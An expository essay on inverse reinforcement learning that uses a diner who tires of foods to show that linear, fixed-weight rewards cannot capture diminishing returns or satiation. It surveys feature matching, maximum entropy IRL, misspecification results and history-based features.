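# Satiation and Diminishing Returns in Demonstrated Preferences, and the Limits of Linear Rewards

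## Diminishing returns, satiation and the linear reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function that the behaviour of a person, animal or machine appears to maximise. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Much of the IRL literature assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation, with fixed weights, so the hundredth unit of a feature adds as much value as the first. People and animals mostly don't value things this way. They get full or bored, and often they only wanted two or three of something to begin with.

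For example, a diner might value ten meals, a of them food A and b of them food B, at 3√a + 2√b. The diner prefers A, since ten meals of A are worth 9.49 and ten of B only 6.32, but the best whole-number split is seven of A and three of B, worth 11.40. This is because each food's marginal value, the value that one more meal of it adds, falls as the diner eats more of it. The first meal of A adds 3, the second 1.24 and the seventh 0.59, and an eighth would add 0.55. The first meal of B adds 2 and the third 0.64, and a fourth would add 0.54. At seven and three, either swap would lower the total, since replacing a meal of B with one of A loses 0.64 and gains 0.55, and replacing a meal of A with one of B loses 0.59 and gains 0.54. An observer who tries to infer what the diner values from the ten meals alone faces an IRL problem.

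### The meals as a decision problem

IRL usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of choice over time. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor, a distribution over starting states and a reward function. For the diner, the state is the dish on the table and the day number, and the action is the order for the next day. The transition probabilities give the chance of each dish arriving after each order. If the kitchen never runs out, an order for A always brings A. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. The meals example doesn't discount, so a meal on day ten counts as much as a meal on day one.

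"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The reward usually depends only on these too, which causes much of the difficulty with satiation. If the state holds only today's dish and today's date, the reward for eating A today cannot depend on how often the diner has already eaten A.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Order A for the first seven days and B for the last three" is a policy, and so is "every day, order A with probability 0.7".

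Features are numbers computed from the state. In their highway driving example, Abbeel and Ng suggest features for whether the car has just collided with another and whether it is in the middle lane. For the diner, φ_A equals 1 when the dish is A and 0 otherwise, and φ_B does the same for B. Adding up a feature over an episode gives its feature count, here 7 for φ_A and 3 for φ_B. The expected feature count is the average count over the episodes a policy produces. Ordering A with probability 0.7 each day also gives expected counts of 7 and 3, although the actual counts over ten days may be 8 and 2 or 5 and 5.

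The occupancy measure is a finer record of the same kind. It is the share of time that a policy is expected to spend in each pairing of a state with an action, for instance "A on the table on day four, B ordered for tomorrow". Add the shares of all the pairings with A on the table and the seven-and-three diner comes out at 0.7. Multiply by ten meals and the feature count of 7 is back. (Some writers leave out the division by total time and work with a discounted sum of visits, which changes only the scale.)

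### Constant marginal value

IRL has used weighted sums as rewards from the beginning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave one algorithm for problems with few enough states to list a reward for each, and another for problems with possibly infinitely many states. The second represents the reward as a linear function of features. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that compares IRL with its counterpart in econometrics, Ng and Russell wanted IRL both to model how humans and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward to pursue. Later work kept the linear form, and *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) lists eight influential methods published between 2000 and 2011 that share it.

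In symbols, a linear reward is

r(s) = w·φ(s),

where φ(s) is the vector of features of state s and w is a vector of fixed weights. For the meals this is just w_A φ_A + w_B φ_B. The value of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of its rewards, and Abbeel and Ng get from there to feature counts in a few lines:

V(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t) ]

= E[ Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t) ]

= w · E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ]

= w · μ(π).

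The second line substitutes the linear form. The third moves w outside the sum and the expectation, which is valid because w is the same at every step, regardless of what happened before. The remaining expectation is the vector of expected feature counts, μ(π). If one of those counts rises by one unit and the others stay fixed, value rises by that feature's weight, whether the count went from 0 to 1 or from 99 to 100. The marginal value of each feature is therefore necessarily constant.

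For the diner the consequence is drastic. With a + b = 10, total value is

w_A a + w_B (10 − a) = 10 w_B + (w_A − w_B) a,

a straight line in a. If A has the larger weight, the best plan is ten meals of A. If B has, it is ten of B. If the weights are equal, every split ties with every other. No pair of weights makes seven and three better than all the alternatives.

Averaging feature counts also loses information. Abbeel and Ng point out that one can mix two policies by tossing a biased coin once, at the start, and following the chosen policy throughout. Suppose the diner eats A ten times with probability 0.7 and B ten times with probability 0.3. The expected counts are again 7 and 3, so under any linear reward this gamble is as good as the planned split. Under 3√a + 2√b, it is worth 8.54 on average, compared with 11.40 for the planned split. Tossing the coin again each day gives an average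 of 11.22. Expected feature counts are enough to determine a policy's value if the reward is linear in those features, but not in general otherwise.

Discounting doesn't fix this. It makes earlier meals count for more than later ones, but it shrinks the value of a given day's meal by the same factor whether that meal is the first of A or the seventh.

Learning from people's judgements of behaviour, rather than their demonstrations, can rely on the same assumption. Burchfiel and colleagues infer rewards from an expert's single score for a whole performance, which they compare to a judge's mark for an Olympic routine or a food critic's rating of a dish. Their method needs the score to approximate a sum of hidden moment-by-moment rewards. If a critic enjoys each of five rich courses on its own but marks the dinner down because there were five, the score doesn't meet this condition. Burchfiel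 and colleagues also note that ordinary IRL will fail to learn an appropriate policy from an expert who isn't maximising a sum of rewards.

### Four ways for value to change

This section distinguishes diminishing returns, satiation and two related concepts, because a reward function that can represent one may not be able to represent another. The first two terms are often used as synonyms.

Diminishing returns means that marginal value falls as the amount already obtained rises. On a cold night, the first blanket provides most of the warmth and each further one adds less. Total value depends only on the amounts, not on order or timing. Under the diner's 3√a + 2√b, for example, seven As and three Bs are worth 11.40 in any order, whether eaten over ten days or ten months. Marginal value need not fall to zero. For the diner, a hundredth meal of A would still add 0.15.

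Saturation means that beyond some amount, more of a good adds no value. A family of four has no use for a fifth theatre ticket, at least if they can't resell it. Again, only the amount matters, not the order in which the tickets arrive or the time between them.

Economists usually trace these ideas to Hermann Heinrich Gossen, a Prussian official who published a theory of pleasure in 1854. Meijer and Vogel (2000), in *The fate of new ideas*, credit him with the law of diminishing marginal utility, on which the later marginalist schools built. His wording differs slightly from theirs. Under his first law, in the translation quoted by van Daal (2012) in *The Entwickelung According to Gossen*, pleasure falls continuously if we go on satisfying the same enjoyment "without interruption until satiety is ultimately reached". The words "without interruption" set a condition on time, which the square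 root lacks. Under Gossen's second law, the best way to divide money among pleasures is to make the last atom spent on each yield the same pleasure. The diner follows this law as closely as whole meals allow. If the meals were divisible, the best split would be 6.92 and 3.08, where a little more of either food adds value at the same rate, 0.57 per meal.

Alfred Marshall later deliberately excluded changes over time from the law of diminishing marginal utility. In *Principles of Economics*, he assumes that a man's tastes have no time to alter. Someone who hears a great deal of good music and likes it more and more is therefore no exception to the law, because he "is not the same at the beginning as at the end of it". Diminishing returns in this sense describes how much one person, at one moment, would value more of a thing if he had a larger or smaller supply of it.

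Satiation, in the sense that matters for behaviour over time, wears off. Marginal value falls with recent consumption and recovers as time passes, so amount, order and timing all matter. In his account of Gossen's law in *Natural Value* (1889), Wieser writes that food allays the desire for it only "for a certain time", and that too much may turn the desire into disgust. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, who study recommender systems, give two everyday examples in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2021). A song loses its appeal when it is played over and over but regains it after the listener has heard other music for a while, and pizza for dinner disappoints someone who had pizza for lunch.

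Their model is simple enough to try on the meals. Leaving out random noise, the reward for consuming an item is

b − λs,

where b is here the item's base reward, s its current satiation level and λ the strength of the effect. After each step the new level is γ(s + 1) if the person has just consumed the item and γs if not, with γ now standing for the fraction of satiation that carries over. Give both foods a base reward of 3, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. Eating A day after day then yields 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.13 and so on, levelling off at 2. Over four days, the order AABB yields 11 and ABAB yields 11.5, from identical amounts. Timing matters separately from order: two meals of A on consecutive days yield 5.5, and with an empty day between them 5.75. No function of the totals a and b can reproduce these differences.

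The best-known evidence that satiation is specific to particular things, and not just the result of a full stomach, comes from Rolls, Rolls and colleagues (1981), in *Sensory Specific Satiety in Man*. They had noticed that monkeys which had eaten their fill of one food refused it but still accepted others. In their first experiment, 32 students tasted eight foods and rated each from +2 (very pleasant) to −2 (very unpleasant), ate one of them for lunch until they had had enough, and then rated all eight again. Two minutes after the meal, the rating of the eaten food had dropped by 0.97 on average, and the ratings of the other seven by 0.27. At twenty minutes, the drops were 0.83 and 0.26. Seven of the eight foods showed this pattern, but the students who ate roast beef went on liking it.

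A second experiment linked the ratings to how much people ate. Rolls and colleagues gave 24 students a lunch of either sausages or cheese on crackers, took ratings, and then served an unexpected second course. Students who got the other food ate 2,937 kilojoules of it on average, and those who got the same food again ate 1,394. The more a student's liking for a food had fallen, the less of it they ate in the second course (a rank correlation of 0.68).

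The experiments tested small groups of students, and twenty minutes is too short to show much recovery, so they are far better evidence that satiation is specific than of how it wears off. Eating sausages also lowered the students' liking for chicken. *Ingestive Classics*, a retrospective from the Society for the Study of Ingestive Behavior, attributes such spillovers mainly to shared sensory qualities and only weakly to the type of nutrient. A savoury dish makes other savoury dishes less appealing but leaves dessert appealing. Satiation therefore seems to build up on something like "savoury" at least as much as on "sausage", which matters when choosing features for a reward function.

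Variety seeking is valuing a change from what one recently chose. A walker who goes home by the canal today only because he walked through the park yesterday is seeking variety. This value depends on the order of choices and need not depend on the time between them. For example, the sequence AABB contains one change, while ABAB contains three. Novelty seeking is similar, but it is valuing what one has never done before, as when a traveller picks cities she has not yet visited. A second visit never regains the value of the first, no matter how long she waits.

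Satiation can itself produce variety seeking. Consumers switch brands even after researchers control for factors such as price and promotion, and the usual explanation, Liu and colleagues report, has been that people get utility from the change itself. Yet in their own model, which includes no taste for change, the best plan for a set of equally good and equally satiating items is to cycle through them in a fixed order. Someone who loves change and someone who only tires of things could easily make the same choices, which makes satiation hard to distinguish from a taste for variety.

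### Linear in features, not in goods

A linear reward is less restrictive than it sounds, because its features don't have to be raw quantities of goods. Abbeel and Ng mention "maintaining a reasonable speed" among the things a driver trades off. Presumably drivers want more speed only up to a point. A designer can capture that with a feature equal to 1 inside some band of speeds and 0 outside. The reward is then linear in this feature but not in speed, and each additional second at a reasonable speed adds the same value.

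The same trick works for the meals if the state includes a running tally of each food. The feature for A takes the value √n − √(n − 1) when the n-th meal of A arrives, B has a matching feature, and the weights are 3 and 2. Over ten days with a meals of A and b meals of B, this linear reward adds up to 3√a + 2√b, so the best split is seven meals of A and three of B. This requires the tally and a designer who already knows to use a square root. Amounts present at a single moment don't require a tally, because a feature can be the square root of the grams on today's plate.

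Making the reward a more flexible function of the current state does not remove the need for memory. Rawat and Rust describe later IRL methods in which neural networks replace hand-made features, so the reward can be almost any function of its inputs. But total value is still a sum over time, which can be written by multiplying each entry of the occupancy measure by the matching reward and adding the results. Each further visit to the same state and action therefore adds the same amount. A network whose only input is the dish on the table can give A any value, but it must give A that same value every time.

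Allowing for small errors in the reward doesn't help much either. Abbeel and Ng show that when the true reward is a weighted sum of features plus an error that varies from state to state, the learned policy falls short of the expert's by at most an amount proportional to the largest error. But this guarantee requires the error to be a function of the state. The reward of a diner who has grown tired of A depends on past meals, not just today's dish and date, so the guarantee doesn't cover it unless the state records those meals.

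A researcher can model someone who eats seven meals of A and three of B in four ways. The first is to keep fixed weights and plain counts, and attribute the mixture to indifference between the foods or to noise in the choices. The second is to keep the weights fixed but add features that record history. The third is to let the weights change with an internal state such as hunger. The fourth is to stop adding rewards meal by meal and instead score the whole course of behaviour with a non-linear function such as 3√a + 2√b. Two disputes are relevant to this choice. One is about how much choices alone can reveal about satiation, and the other is about whether maximising a reward with constant marginal value leads to harmful extremes, of which ten meals of A would be a very mild case.

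## Reading varied behaviour as indifference or noise

The usual explanation of seven meals of A and three of B assigns each food one fixed weight and attributes the variety to how the diner chooses. The diner may not care which food arrives, or may prefer A but sometimes order B because of a mistake, a whim or a circumstance the observer cannot see.

### The case for fixed weights

Fixed weights can predict real behaviour well. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tracked 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh by GPS for twelve weeks and tried to predict the route of each trip from its start and end. The road map had more than 300,000 segments, but the reward had only 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, each with a fixed weight. They trained the model on about 1,850 trips and tested it on 7,403 others. On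 average, its most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance the driver covered, while a model that always predicted the fastest route matched 72.4%.

Route choice suits a fixed reward, though, because a driver with a destination has little reason to tire of left turns. Ziebart and colleagues also compared their model only with other fixed-reward models. The approach does scale. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of IRL, researchers fitted a route reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

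Simple rewards also need less data. With two foods, the observer has to estimate only the difference between their weights. A model of satiation needs at least two more numbers for each food, one for how quickly the diner tires of it and one for how quickly its appeal returns. That makes at least five numbers to estimate, and ten meals provide little data for doing so. The extra structure may also be false. The kitchen may have run out of A on three days, or a friend may have picked the restaurant. An observer who concludes from the mixture of meals that the diner tires of A would then be mistaking the effect of circumstances for satiation.

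Nor does noise have to mean error. Rawat and Rust point out that in an MDP one action is nearly always strictly the best in each state, so an optimal policy doesn't mix, yet most policies that researchers estimate from data do. Econometricians resolve this by assuming that the decision maker sees more than the observer does. Suppose that each day each dish gets a random bonus that only the diner knows about, and the diner orders the dish with the higher total. If the bonuses are independent draws from an extreme value distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), the probability of ordering A is

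P(A) = e^(w_A) / (e^(w_A) + e^(w_B)).

Rawat and Rust show that much of modern IRL uses the same formula, under the name softmax. So a diner whose choices fit it perfectly may never make a mistake, and may have a good reason for every B. Satiation is also a hidden circumstance of this kind, but it depends on what the diner has been eating rather than being drawn afresh each day.

### Corners and ties

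If the diner makes no mistakes and has no hidden reasons, fixed weights can explain the mixture only as indifference. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) explain why geometrically, using occupancy measures, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. The occupancy measure is a vector, d, with an entry for each state-action pair. Some policy can achieve d if no entry is negative and d satisfies a set of linear equations, one per state, which balance the time spent in a state against the flow of visits into it. These conditions define a polytope, a flat-sided shape that usually has far more than three dimensions. The value of d is r·d, where r lists the reward for each pair. Finding the best policy therefore means maximising a linear function over a polytope.

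A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. From any other point, one can move at least a little way in two opposite directions without leaving the polytope. If the function rises in one of those directions, the point wasn't the best. Otherwise the function stays constant in both, and one can keep going until an edge or face blocks the way, then repeat the argument there with one dimension fewer, until only a corner is left. Points between corners can also be optimal, but only when several corners tie for the maximum, in which case every point between those corners is optimal too.

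With ten meals, the diner's achievable feature counts lie on the line segment from (10, 0), all A, to (0, 10), all B. The point (7, 3) lies between these ends, so it is optimal only if both ends are, which requires w_A = w_B. Kim and colleagues work with the whole set of rewards that make a given behaviour optimal. For ten meals of A, that set contains every pair of weights with w_A at least as large as w_B, which is half of all the possibilities. For seven meals of A and three of B, it shrinks to the line w_A = w_B, where every split is equally good.

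(The full polytope offers one more way out. Since the diner's state includes the day number, "A for seven days, then B for three" is a deterministic policy and forms a corner of its own. A reward that paid for A on days one to seven and for B on the last three would make it the unique best plan. But this is a reward for following a timetable, and it would fail as soon as the diner ate the same meals in a different order.)

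Over a single run of ten meals, indifference is a reasonable hypothesis. Someone who tossed a fair coin each day would get a split at least as uneven as seven to three about 34% of the time. Over a hundred meals, a split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 would come up less than once in ten thousand tries. But such a split would rule out only the fair coin. An indifferent diner might follow any habit at all, so indifference doesn't predict any particular split and can't be refuted by one. Ziebart and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which every weight is zero and all behaviour is optimal.

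Using the inferred weights to choose the diner's meals can lead to poor choices. Under equal weights, ten meals of B score as high as any other mix of ten, but the diner would get little more than half as much value from them as from seven meals of A and three of B.

### Matching the averages

Abbeel and Ng found a way to put this ambiguity to one side. They don't claim to recover the expert's weights. Instead, their algorithm looks for behaviour with the same expected feature counts as the expert, because any two policies with equal counts have equal value under every linear reward. It has six steps:

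1. Pick any policy to start with, and compute its expected feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats the best policy found so far by the widest margin, t. The weight vector may have length at most 1, since otherwise scaling it up would widen the margin without limit.
3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for a reward with those weights.
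5. Compute the feature counts of that policy and add it to the list.
6. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the algorithm is applied to the diner, the expert here, whose counts are (7, 3), and starts with the policy of always ordering B. That policy's counts are (0, 10), so the expert is ahead by 7 on A and behind by 7 on B. Weights of 0.71 on A and −0.71 on B give the widest margin, t = 9.90. The best policy under those weights is ten meals of A, so the list of policies now contains both extremes. Whichever dish has the larger weight, always ordering it beats the expert. Step 2 therefore sets the weights equal, which gives t = 0, and the algorithm stops.

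The algorithm has produced a list of two policies, neither of which resembles the diner's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to finish. The designer can inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one, which here means ten meals of A, worth 9.49 to the diner. Or the designer can find the mixture of listed policies whose average counts come closest to the expert's. That mixture is the single coin toss again, all A with probability 0.7 and otherwise all B. It matches the average counts exactly but is worth only 8.54. The diner gets ten identical meals every time, and with probability 0.3 they are all the less preferred food. The result also depends on the starting policy. If step 1 picks "toss a fair coin every day" instead of "always B", the final mixture is that policy with probability 0.6 and all A with probability 0.4. The average counts are again (7, 3), but the value is 10.41.

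None of this contradicts the guarantee, which Abbeel and Ng derive in one line. Let π be the policy that the algorithm returns and μ_E the expert's feature counts. Then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε,

for any weights w of length at most 1. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the second holds because the algorithm has matched the counts to within ε. The designer never has to know w, and the expert doesn't even have to be optimal. But the left-hand side measures value as w·μ, so the guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in the chosen features. The algorithm therefore has no basis for choosing among the three ways of reaching (7, 3), which are worth 11.40, 10.41 and 8.54 to the diner.

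What a designer gets in exchange for the linear assumption is a method whose appetite for data doesn't grow with the size of the world. Abbeel and Ng prove that

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) log(2k/δ)

demonstrations are enough to come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, where k is the number of features. The number of states doesn't appear in this formula. With two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, coming within 1 unit of the expert, on a scale where the maximum is 10, takes at most about 1,750 demonstrations. The bound is a worst case, and it would be the same for a town with ten restaurants or ten thousand.

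### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues objected that many mixtures of policies have the same feature counts, as the diner's do, and that Abbeel and Ng gave no principle for choosing between them. Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the probability distribution over whole courses of behaviour that matches the counts and is otherwise as uncommitted as possible, meaning the one with the highest entropy. Entropy, −Σ P ln P, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The mixture set by one coin toss at the start has very low entropy because it puts all the probability on two of the 1,024 possible ten-meal sequences.

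To find the distribution for the diner, maximise −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) over all sequences ζ, subject to an average of 7 meals of A and 3 of B. Attach a multiplier to each of these conditions, call them w_A and w_B, and set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero. The result is

P(ζ) = e^(w_A a + w_B b) / Z,

where a and b are the counts in the sequence and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers turn out to be the weights of a linear reward, and a sequence becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. Because the exponent is a sum over meals, the formula splits into ten independent choices, each with the softmax probability that the econometricians' random bonuses gave. To get seven meals of A on average, P(A) has to be 0.7, so

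w_A − w_B = ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3) = 0.85.

Larger problems have no such shortcut, so a computer finds the weights by trial and correction. The slope of the likelihood is the observed counts minus the counts that the current weights predict. With equal weights, the model predicts 5 meals of A where the diner ate 7, so A's weight goes up. With a difference of 0.5 between the weights, it predicts 6.22, and at 0.85 the prediction matches the observed count.

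This describes the diner clearly better than the single coin toss does, and its average value is only 0.18 below that of the diner's own plan. Yet the variety comes entirely from the entropy term. (Entropy is itself a concave function of behaviour, one of several that a designer could use to score a whole course of behaviour.) The more strongly a system pursues the learned reward, the worse the result is for the diner. Doubling the learned weights raises the probability of A to 0.84 and lowers the average value from 11.22 to 10.88. If an engineer maximises the learned reward alone, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, the result is ten meals of A, with a value of 9.49.

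The table compares five ways of feeding the diner, with B's weight set to 0 and A's to 0.85.

| Ten meals | Average counts (A, B) | Value under the learned reward | Value under 3√a + 2√b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned seven and three | 7, 3 | 5.93 | 11.40 |
| A with probability 0.7 each day | 7, 3 | 5.93 | 11.22 |
| All A with probability 0.7, otherwise all B | 7, 3 | 5.93 | 8.54 |
| All A | 10, 0 | 8.47 | 9.49 |
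| All B | 0, 10 | 0 | 6.32 |

The model's choices also don't depend on past meals. After nine meals of A, it still picks A with probability 0.7, although a tenth would add 0.49 and a first B would add 2. A diner who always ordered whichever food added more that day would have switched to B on the second day, when another A would have added 1.24.

A good prediction score can hide this. Ziebart and colleagues tested their taxi model partly by comparing its most likely route with the one the driver took. In the fitted meal model, the most likely sequence is ten of A, with a probability of 2.8%, while any particular sequence with seven of A and three of the other meal has a probability of 0.2%. Tested this way, the model would predict A every day and get 70% of the meals right, but miss the variety altogether.

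There is also some reason to doubt the figure of 0.85, because it measures strength of preference and rests on the assumption that people choose a better option more often the better it is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers what an observer can infer from watching an agent that is still learning. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average regret approaches zero over time, the behaviour in general reveals only which action the agent prefers in each state. If the observer assumes that the agent chooses by a softmax rule, the observer can bound the error in the inferred reward, with a bound that depends on how often the agent visits each state. The paper argues that this assumption is strange for people with limited abilities, because choosing with exactly these probabilities requires perfect knowledge of what every action is worth.

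With satiation, frequency can be a poor guide to value. Suppose that a diner's first meal of B is worth 5 and any further B is worth nothing, while A is worth 3√a as before. The best ten meals are then nine of A and one of B, for a total of 14. Maximum entropy IRL infers that A's weight exceeds B's by ln 9, or 2.20, although the single B was the most valuable meal of the ten. A system that maximised the learned reward would choose ten meals of A and lose 4.51. Kim and colleagues argue more generally that fitting by likelihood tends to give higher reward to whatever the demonstrator does often, even where it isn't optimal. They prove that a maximum entropy estimator can keep picking rewards under which the true expert is suboptimal by a fixed amount, even on data that would bring their own method arbitrarily close to a correct answer. Their proof concerns several demonstrators with different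 levels of skill, not satiation, but the underlying weakness is similar.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

If the diner satiates, an observer who assumes fixed weights and noise has the wrong model of the diner. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) examine how much such errors matter in general. They define a behavioural model as a rule that turns a reward into a policy, and they study the three most common in IRL. Under optimality, the demonstrator always takes a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how consistently the demonstrator picks the better option. Under maximal causal entropy, a later refinement of the method used for the taxis, the demonstrator maximises reward plus a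 bonus for unpredictability.

The two noisy models make the same predictions for the diner, because every order leaves the same options open for the following days. They can differ in other settings. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. Their maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann-rational driver picks between the two first roads with equal probability, so the lone route gets a probability of one half and the others one quarter each. An observer who saw those frequencies and assumed the maximum entropy model would wrongly conclude that the lone route was better by ln 2, or about 0.69.

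Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong value of β does not change how the inferred reward ranks policies. If the observer thinks the diner is twice as consistent as the diner really is, the inferred difference halves to 0.42, but A still comes out ahead. This is reassuring for current practice. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), Boltzmann rationality is still the standard model of human choice when researchers infer a reward from people's comparisons of a language model's answers, and they usually treat β as one fixed number.

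Few errors other than a wrong β are safe. Suppose the observer uses model f and the demonstrator follows model g. Skalse and Abate show that f is safe only if g amounts to applying f to an altered reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. They also show which alterations preserve the ranking: multiplying the reward by a positive constant, shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same, and potential shaping. Potential shaping gives the agent reward for entering a state and takes back an equivalent amount, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves. Any other departure from f will, for some true reward, lead to an inferred reward that ranks policies wrongly.

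This test counts even a trivial error in the ranking as a failure. A sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), replaced it with a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated. The results were worse than a reader might expect from a finer scale.

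The first concerns small errors in the observed policy. If the inferred weight difference is +0.01, the diner orders A with probability 0.5025, and if it is −0.01, with probability 0.4975. The two policies differ by one meal in 200, but the rewards behind them are exact opposites. Skalse and Abate concede that this isn't very alarming in itself, since it only affects rewards close to zero, but they prove that requiring a minimum reward size doesn't help. A large reward can still contain almost no preference, because most of it may consist of amounts that cancel out along every path. They conclude that no behavioural model in which policies vary continuously with the reward, including both noisy ones, can guarantee a distance below 1, however small the error in the policy.

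The second concerns the discount factor. Suppose a traveller can go from home to the station directly or through a park, and discounts each step by 0.89. Pay the traveller 890 for entering the park and charge 1,000 for leaving it. The charge comes one step later, so it is worth 0.89 × 1,000 = 890 at the start. It cancels the payment, and the traveller's behaviour doesn't change. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.90 would calculate that the same payments make the park route worse by 10. The observer therefore can't tell from the traveller's behaviour whether the payments are part of the reward, even though they matter under the observer's own assumptions. Scaling up the payments makes the difference between the two rewards as large as one likes, however small the error in the discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in every environment where actions affect what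 comes next, and that a slight mistake about the probabilities of different outcomes causes the same sort of problem.

These are worst cases. One badly matched pair of rewards is enough for a model to fail the test, even if it does well on nearly all others, and few real people have preferences that involve being paid 890 to enter a park. Skalse and Abate accept this and suggest that restricting the rewards under consideration might avoid some of the negative results, provided the true reward remains in the restricted set.

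*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, gives more reason for hope. They too found that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred reward. But if the human's policy satisfies a condition they call log-concavity, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. In experiments with several kinds of bias in different environments, and with real human behaviour, the inferred reward consistently improved as the model came closer to what people did.

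Skalse and Abate dispute the theory behind this. Hong and colleagues measure the error as the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers, which can be tiny for rewards that rank policies in opposite orders and huge for rewards that rank them identically. They also assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and they leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. The experiments are harder to dismiss. Skalse and Abate's own longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports that Chan and colleagues found much the same in 2021. Wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the reward, and less wrong ones to smaller errors. The two positions are compatible, since a method can lack any guarantee and still usually improve with a better model. Which matters more depends on the purpose, because someone who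 only wants to predict taxi routes can check the predictions, while someone who wants to know what a person values, and will act on the answer, has no comparable check.

For the diner, restricting the set of rewards removes the problem with the discount factor. With only two weights to learn, the observer can't add rewards that cancel, and a wrong discount factor only rescales the difference between A and B. But the same restriction excludes 3√a + 2√b. Skalse and Abate's theorems assume that the true reward is among those the observer considers, so they don't show how large the error from satiation will be. A better model of the noise won't reduce that error, because for any β and any noise model, the best plan under the learned reward is still a single food unless the weights tie. An observer who wants seven and three to be the best plan has to change the reward, and whether the diner's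 choices contain enough evidence to justify that is a separate question.

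## Keeping the reward linear and adding features for history

A defender of linear rewards can accept this account of the diner's appetite and still keep the weighted sum. On this view, seven meals of A and three of B show only that the observer described the meals too coarsely. The first A after a week of B and the eighth A in a row are different experiences, and features that treat them as the same event erase the difference before any weights are applied. The defender would add the missing history to the state and leave the rest of IRL unchanged.

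### A feature for every meal

With a running tally of each food in the state, square-root features already let a linear reward add up to 3√a + 2√b. A more general version gives every "nth meal of A" its own feature, equal to 1 on the day the diner eats that meal and 0 on every other day. Meals of B get matching features, which makes twenty over ten days. Let the nth meal of A have weight 3(√n − √(n − 1)) and the nth meal of B weight 2(√n − √(n − 1)):

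| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.00 | 1.24 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| B | 2.00 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

In the sum over *a* meals of A, each square root cancels against the one in the next term, leaving 3√*a*, so the total value and the best plan are the same as before. A diner who always orders the food with the larger next weight eats A, B, A, A, B, A, A, A, B, A.

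The reward is an ordinary weighted sum with fixed weights, so the usual IRL methods apply without modification. Separate weights also spare the designer from guessing the square root, because twenty free weights can follow any curve, even one that rises before it falls. Abbeel and Ng's method of matching feature counts now gives a sensible answer too. The single coin toss between ten As and ten Bs has an expected count of 0.7 for "eighth meal of A", where the diner's count is 0. Only a policy that always serves exactly seven As and three Bs matches all twenty counts. (Their worst-case bound on the number of demonstrations, under the same assumptions as before, rises from about 1,750 to about 26,700.)

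### Caps, novelty and fading memory

Saturation is easier to handle because the tally can stop once further items add nothing. For the family of four, each of the first four theatre tickets gets the same weight and any further ticket gets zero, so the tally can stop at "four or more" and needs only five values. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar task, in which an agent collects items from several groups on a grid and only a fixed number from each group count. The paper points out that no sum of rewards for locations can represent this task, but a sum can if the state includes a tally for each group.

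A novelty bonus needs a feature that equals 1 on the first visit to a place and 0 on later visits, so the state must record which places the agent has visited. For a traveller choosing among 20 cities, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible records. Prajapat and colleagues reject this approach for their own problems because the number of states grows exponentially, and use submodular rewards on the set of visited states instead.

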